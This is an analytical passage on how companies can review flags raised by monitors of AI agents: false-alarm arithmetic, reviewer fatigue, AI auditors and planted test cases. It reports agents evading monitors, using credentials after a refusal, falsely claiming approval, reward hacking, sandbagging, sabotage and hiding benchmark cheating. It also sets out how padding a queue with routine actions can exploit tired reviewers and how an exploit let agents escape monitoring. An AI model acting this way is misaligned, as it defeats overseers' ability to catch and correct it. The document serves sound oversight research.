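Anthropic's statement that reviews almost always happen within a week describes only the transcripts that people reviewed, so it has the same limitation if the promise is human review of every flag. Suppose 100,000 flags arrive evenly over the company's first week of monitoring and people review 50 of them. By the end of the week, the flags have waited about 3.5 days each, or 350,000 days in total. Dividing that total by the 50 reviews gives an estimated average wait of 7,000 days, or about 19 years. After ten such weeks, the same calculation gives about 190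 years. The estimate keeps rising because nearly all of these flags aren't waiting for a person. The filter has already dealt with them, and whether they count as settled depends on whether a filter's decision can settle a flag.

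## Whether a human reviewer's decision can be relied on

Reviewer progress requires the reviewer to decide on every flag, but not to decide carefully. If the reviewer had mistaken the password flag for another false alarm and dismissed it after four seconds, the flag would count as settled even though the old password still worked.

Pressure to settle every flag can make reviewers' decisions worse. Pistillo and colleagues write that the volume and speed of AI output force reviewers either to rubber-stamp it, approving it without really examining it, or to pass the review on to more AI agents. The temptation to rubber-stamp depends partly on how many flags turn out to be real.

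### How many flags are real

The share of flags that are real depends on the detection rate d (the fraction of bad runs the monitor flags), the false-alarm rate f (the fraction of harmless runs it flags) and the fraction p of all runs that are bad:

share of flags that are real = pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

Suppose 20 of the example company's 40,000 daily runs contain something a reviewer ought to stop, and the monitor catches 80% of them.

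1. The monitor flags 16 of the 20 bad runs.
2. It raises 200 flags a day, so the other 184 are false alarms.
3. Those 184 come from 39,980 harmless runs, which makes the false-alarm rate 0.46%.
4. The share of flags that are real is 16/200, or 8%.

This monitor correctly ignores more than 99.5% of harmless runs, but 92% of its flags are false alarms because harmless runs far outnumber bad ones. That share would be very different if bad runs were more or less common.

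| Bad runs a day | Bad runs flagged | False alarms | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 (1 in 50) | 640 | 180 | 78% |
| 20 (1 in 2,000) | 16 | 184 | 8% |
| 1 (1 in 40,000) | 0.8 | 184 | 0.4% |

Which row is realistic depends on what the company counts as bad. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) found severe cases of evading monitors in about 2% of 8,600 real coding sessions, and severe cases of overstating success in about another 2%. For example, agents merged code without authorisation or falsely claimed that a review agent had approved it. A company that wants reviewers to stop this behaviour is near the top row, while one looking only for break-ins is probably nearer the bottom.

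In the middle row, a reviewer who dismissed all 200 flags unread would be right 92% of the time. Her managers couldn't distinguish her from a careful colleague by accuracy, and they might prefer her because she is faster.

### What AI auditors achieve on real logs

In *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, Hall and Thompson (2026) measured detection and false-alarm rates for AI models that read agents' logs. The models looked for reward hacking, where an agent cheats to get a better score, and sandbagging, where it hides what it can do. The test used MALT, a collection of transcripts that METR (2025) built to check its own monitors against cases people had labelled. Hall and Thompson reran METR's test with newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 4.8.

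At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the strongest AI auditors caught nearly all the reward hacking and around 80% of the sandbagging. OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms*, a news summary, reports catch rates of about 98% for reward hacking and 71–81% for sandbagging, and says reviewers would face 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches.

Many companies would welcome that ratio, since it means 40% of the flags are real. The ratio also depends on how common misbehaviour is. An auditor with a detection rate of 98% and a false-alarm rate of 5% would produce it if about 3.3% of runs were bad. At the example company, where 1 run in 2,000 is bad, the same auditor would raise about 2,000 false alarms a day and catch about 20 bad runs.

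Some auditors do worse, such as one in *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (2026) that flagged 81.5% of unsafe runs and 11.8% of safe ones. Using tuned rules for when to call the auditor cut false alarms to 5.9% of safe runs, but detection fell to 72.8% of unsafe ones.

Hall and Thompson conclude that AI auditors are very useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is, but don't seem feasible where it's important to catch nearly every case. The arithmetic shows why the first job is easier. If an auditor flags a fraction s of all runs, then s = pd + (1 − p)f, and so

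p = (s − f) / (d − f).

If an auditor with the rates above flags 8.1% of runs, then about 3.3% of all runs are bad. Calculating this doesn't require knowing which flags are false, but keeping a promise about every flag requires somebody to decide each case.

The sandbagging result may also overstate the auditors' ability. Researchers typically produce such cases by telling a model to sabotage a task and then editing the instruction out of its reasoning. A model that sandbagged without being told to might leave different traces.

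### A model of a tiring reviewer

Turan models what a large number of flags does to the person reading them. The reviewer in the model judges perfectly until she has handled C cases, and then gets worse with each further case. When she has handled ℓ cases, the probability that she judges a dangerous action correctly is

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C)).

With C = 25, the reviewer's probability of deciding correctly is still 1 at her 25th case. It falls to 0.5 by her 50th and stays at 0.2 from her 65th onwards.

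Suppose this formula describes the example company's reviewers, each reviewer starts fresh every morning, and the 16 real flags arrive at random among the 200.

| Who reviews the 200 flags | Average probability of a correct judgment on a real flag | Real flags recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Five reviewers, 40 flags each | 94% | 15 of 16 |
| Four reviewers, 50 flags each | 87% | 14 of 16 |
| One reviewer, all 200 flags | 38% | 6 of 16 |

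In the last row, the company settles every flag on the day it arrives, but the reviewer dismisses ten real problems.

Turan uses the formula to study how many of an agent's proposed actions a guard should escalate to a person rather than approve itself. Dangerous actions get through when the guard escalates too few, because it approves them itself, and when it escalates too many, because the reviewer tires and approves them. Safety therefore rises and then falls as the escalation rate increases. On a set of 125 actions, mostly hard cases, with C = 25, the best guard escalated 64% of actions and 42% of the dangerous ones got through. When it escalated everything, 57% got through.

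Turan states plainly that this is a modelling result. Nobody observed any reviewers. The curve follows from the assumption that reviewers tire, and the drop of 0.02 per case and the floor of 0.2 are also assumptions.

The result also depends on the order of the cases, because in the formula a case affects only the reviews that come after it. If the reviewer could read the most suspicious cases first, adding less suspicious ones would never make her worse at reviewing the important ones, and she would have at least a 20% chance of catching a danger that the guard would otherwise have approved. Escalating everything would then be safest. A blocking design can't easily sort cases this way because actions arrive one at a time and agents are waiting, but a company that reviews flags after the fact can sort them each morning.

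Turan's formula also shows how an attacker could exploit fatigue by hiding one harmful action among harmless ones. Suppose the guard escalates 88% of routine actions and the attacker adds 50 of them. About 44 reach the reviewer, so the harmful action is her 45th case, and she approves it with probability 0.02 × 20, or 40%. Against a guard that escalated only 26% of routine actions, the attack's success rate stayed at 0% until the attacker had added about 100. With enough added routine actions, the attack succeeded about 80% of the time against either guard.

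Even a fresh reviewer may have no agreed standard to meet. Turan had an AI model label the 125 actions in the role of three different reviewers. The pragmatic one called 87 safe and the cautious one only 45. Overall agreement among the three was 0.52, on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. People might agree more than these invented reviewers did, but they might not, because some teams would call the agent's shortcut in the password flag a breach and others would call it initiative.

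### Evidence from older kinds of review

Security operations centres, the teams that watch a company's networks for intruders, are the closest existing comparison. Srikumar and Nguyen report that analysts in these centres face thousands of alerts a day, many of them false positives, and routinely miss critical signals. They also report that 71% of these analysts experience burnout.

This carries over fairly well, since the analysts also read the output of automated detectors and have more of it than they can handle. But a burnout figure doesn't measure how many alerts they misjudged. A security analyst is also usually trying to find out whether an outsider has broken in, whereas the password reviewer knew exactly what the agent had done and had to decide whether it was allowed.

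*From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (Raftari, 2026) describes the activity behind OpenAI's alert of 27 June as port scanning, which means probing a computer to see which of its services accept connections. Port scanning has an obvious innocent explanation during an evaluation of hacking skills, because the task may call for it. A reviewer who has seen that explanation hold many times has some reason to accept it again, but accepting it was a mistake in this case.

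People may also be worse at spotting things that rarely appear. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to look for tools in pictures cluttered with objects. The volunteers missed about 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and about 30% when only 1 picture in 100 did. The pictures were no harder, but people who rarely find anything tend to stop looking sooner.

Unlike those pictures, a flag already points to the suspect action, so the password reviewer didn't have to find entry 5,204 herself. Rarity should matter more when the evidence lies elsewhere in a long trajectory, such as in an instruction 300 entries earlier that would have justified or forbidden the action. The experiment also used volunteers who spent seconds on each picture, so the 30% figure shouldn't be applied directly to professionals reading logs.

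Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that people who oversee AI agents gradually lose skill and attention. They draw on Lisanne Bainbridge's "irony of automation" from 1983, which holds that the more a machine does by itself, the less practice its operator gets, so she is least prepared when she finally has to step in. They also argue that users who keep approving an agent's requests stop paying close attention to them.

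Mitchell and colleagues' position paper reviews other people's studies, many of them about people who use AI for their own work. A professional reviewer isn't relying on the agent to finish her own work, so she has less reason to hurry it. But if she never repairs code or administers a database herself, she may gradually lose the knowledge she needs to judge an agent that does. Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating reviewers, training them to notice their own fatigue and giving them regular practice in the underlying work.

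### When the agent explains itself

When an AI agent hands over code, it attaches a description of what it did and why. The reviewer often reads this description before looking at what the agent did, and tends to go along with it. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* (2026) describes an analysis that found this risk. Researchers at the University of Oxford and SaferAI applied safety methods from aviation and nuclear power to a generic AI developer. They identified the risk by examining how such companies work, so they did not measure how often it happens.

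Mitchell and colleagues describe anchoring, in which people are more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own. They also cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do.

Suppose the agent in the password case had written, "Restored the nightly report using the credentials in the project's configuration." The sentence is true but leaves out the refusal that came just before. A reviewer who reads it first will probably see routine maintenance. The company could instead show her the refusal, the use of the password and the database query, ask for a provisional judgment, and then reveal the agent's explanation. This takes longer, and sometimes the explanation clears the agent, so she needs to see it before making her final decision.

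### Giving the review to AI models

AI models don't get bored, and a company can run more of them when flags pile up. They may also be as good as people at some of this work. *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026) tested whether auditors could find sabotage planted in records of research projects. With two audits per record, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 each at least partially identified 17 of the 33 kinds of sabotage. Human auditors matched that only when the researchers pooled all three to six of their audits of each record.

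So a company that replaced its reviewers with these models might lose little accuracy, but the reviewers and the models each failed to identify nearly half the sabotage. Redwood Research similarly found that neither leading models nor people assisted by models reliably caught the sabotage in nine machine-learning projects. Sabotage of research is unusually hard to spot because a deliberately flawed experiment can look like an honest mistake.

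More blatant cheating is easier to catch. In *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), an AI panel that saw only the agents' submissions cleared 33 (6.5%) of 505 runs that had cheated. Reading more of a run's history helped but didn't always settle whether the method supported the scientific claim.

The usual objection to relying on a reviewer's decision is that the reviewer and the agent may share blind spots. Suppose a monitor has raised a real flag, which closes only if two reviewers both clear it, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly doing so. If their mistakes are independent, 1% of real flags close wrongly. If they always make the same mistakes, 10% do, and the second review adds nothing. Two copies of one model are probably closer to the second case, and so are a model and a person who relies on its summary.

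METR's investigation of the break-in at Hugging Face gives some evidence of this. Hall and Thompson quote its finding that GPT-5.6 Sol, the model it used for much of the analysis, would "often uncritically adopt the perspective of the agent" whose transcript it was reading. According to iTnews' *Paranoid OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face to hide benchmark cheating*, the investigators noticed no specific cases of the model lying to them but weren't confident they would have detected it. The analysis used about $400,000 of API credits, or roughly $300 per transcript, so AI review of very long runs can be expensive.

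Using a model from a different developer should help, but developers train their models on much of the same text, and the models may share some errors. Hall and Thompson have only begun to study whether models judge other models from the same company more leniently.

An AI reviewer can also fail to reach a decision. In Hall and Thompson's test, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 refused to label the logs. Hall and Thompson suspected that a different prompt would have gotten the models to label them, but they kept METR's wording to keep the results comparable. If a company's AI filter refuses to read a disturbing log, the company needs to pass the flag to someone else. If it treats the refusal as a dismissal, the agents with the most alarming logs may get the least scrutiny.

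### Planting flags with known answers

Airports test whether their screeners are looking by using software that occasionally adds the image of a gun or a knife to the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. If the screener reports it, the software reveals that it was a test, and if she misses it, the software records the miss and notifies her. Airports use the results to measure screeners' performance, and the added images also mean that screeners see dangerous items more often.

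The example company could do the same with flags by planting 20 invented cases with known answers each day, ten harmful and ten harmless. It needs both kinds because a reviewer who paused every agent would catch all the harmful cases without reading anything. The extra work would raise the load on five reviewers from 0.8 to 0.88, which they can manage.

Planting realistic problems among the flags also makes problems less rare for the reviewer. If 16 of a day's 200 flags are real problems, adding ten planted examples of harmful behavior raises the share of flags the reviewer should catch from 8% to about 12%.

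A test can start at different points in the pipeline. If the company puts a case directly into the queue, it tests only the reviewer and what happens after her decision. If it adds an invented trajectory to the log, it can check whether the monitor raises a flag, whether the flag reaches the queue and stays there, whether somebody takes it and what she decides. To test enforcement as well, the company needs something real to switch off, such as a dummy account whose password the database team has to change.

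If reviewers correctly judge all of the first 60 planted harmful cases, the company can be fairly confident that they miss no more than about 5% of such cases, by the same reasoning as for a random sample of closed flags. A perfect score on only three cases is much weaker evidence. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes a test at Anthropic in which a person working with an automated auditor identified all three models that researchers had trained to sabotage the company, without wrongly accusing either of two harmless ones. A method that catches such models only 37% of the time would still find all three about once in 20 attempts.

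The saboteurs in that test also made no effort to hide, because the researchers hadn't trained them to. Planted flags are limited in the same way, since they test reviewers only on problems that the company's staff thought of. A good score on stolen passwords is weak evidence of how well reviewers would handle an agent that spreads its theft over six weeks. Staff can widen the range by basing planted flags on real incidents, but only on ones that somebody has already noticed.

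Reviewers may learn to recognise the planted cases. If every invented customer has a slightly odd name, a reviewer can get all the planted cases right and approve everything else without checking it. The company can reduce this risk by copying real trajectories and changing one or two steps, and by hiding the list of planted cases from the reviewers' managers as well as the reviewers.

A planted case also can't reveal activity that never enters the part of the pipeline under test. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, METR and Redwood found an exploit that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. A flag planted in the queue would still have reached a reviewer while an agent was using that exploit. Raftari draws a related lesson from the January incident, whose sessions Anthropic's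 first review had left out. A case planted among the sessions that Anthropic did examine could have tested the search but not whether the list of sessions was complete.

### Reading the same flag twice

Nobody has a list of correct decisions for real flags, but the company can still estimate how many problems its reviewers miss by having two of them judge the same flags without seeing each other's decisions.

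Suppose in one day's 200 flags, Ana finds 12 real problems and Ben finds 10, and 8 are on both lists. Ben found 8 of Ana's 12, so he seems to find about two thirds of real problems. If his 10 are two thirds of the total, there are about 15. Together they found 14, so they probably missed one. Biologists estimate fish populations the same way, by marking some fish and counting how many marked ones turn up in the next catch.

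Using two reviewers doubles the work, so the company would do it only on a sample. The estimate is too low if the two reviewers tend to miss the same problems. If both rely on an AI summary that leaves out the agent's refused request, neither will object to the use of the password, and their agreement will make the review look better than it is. At least one of them should therefore work from the original log.
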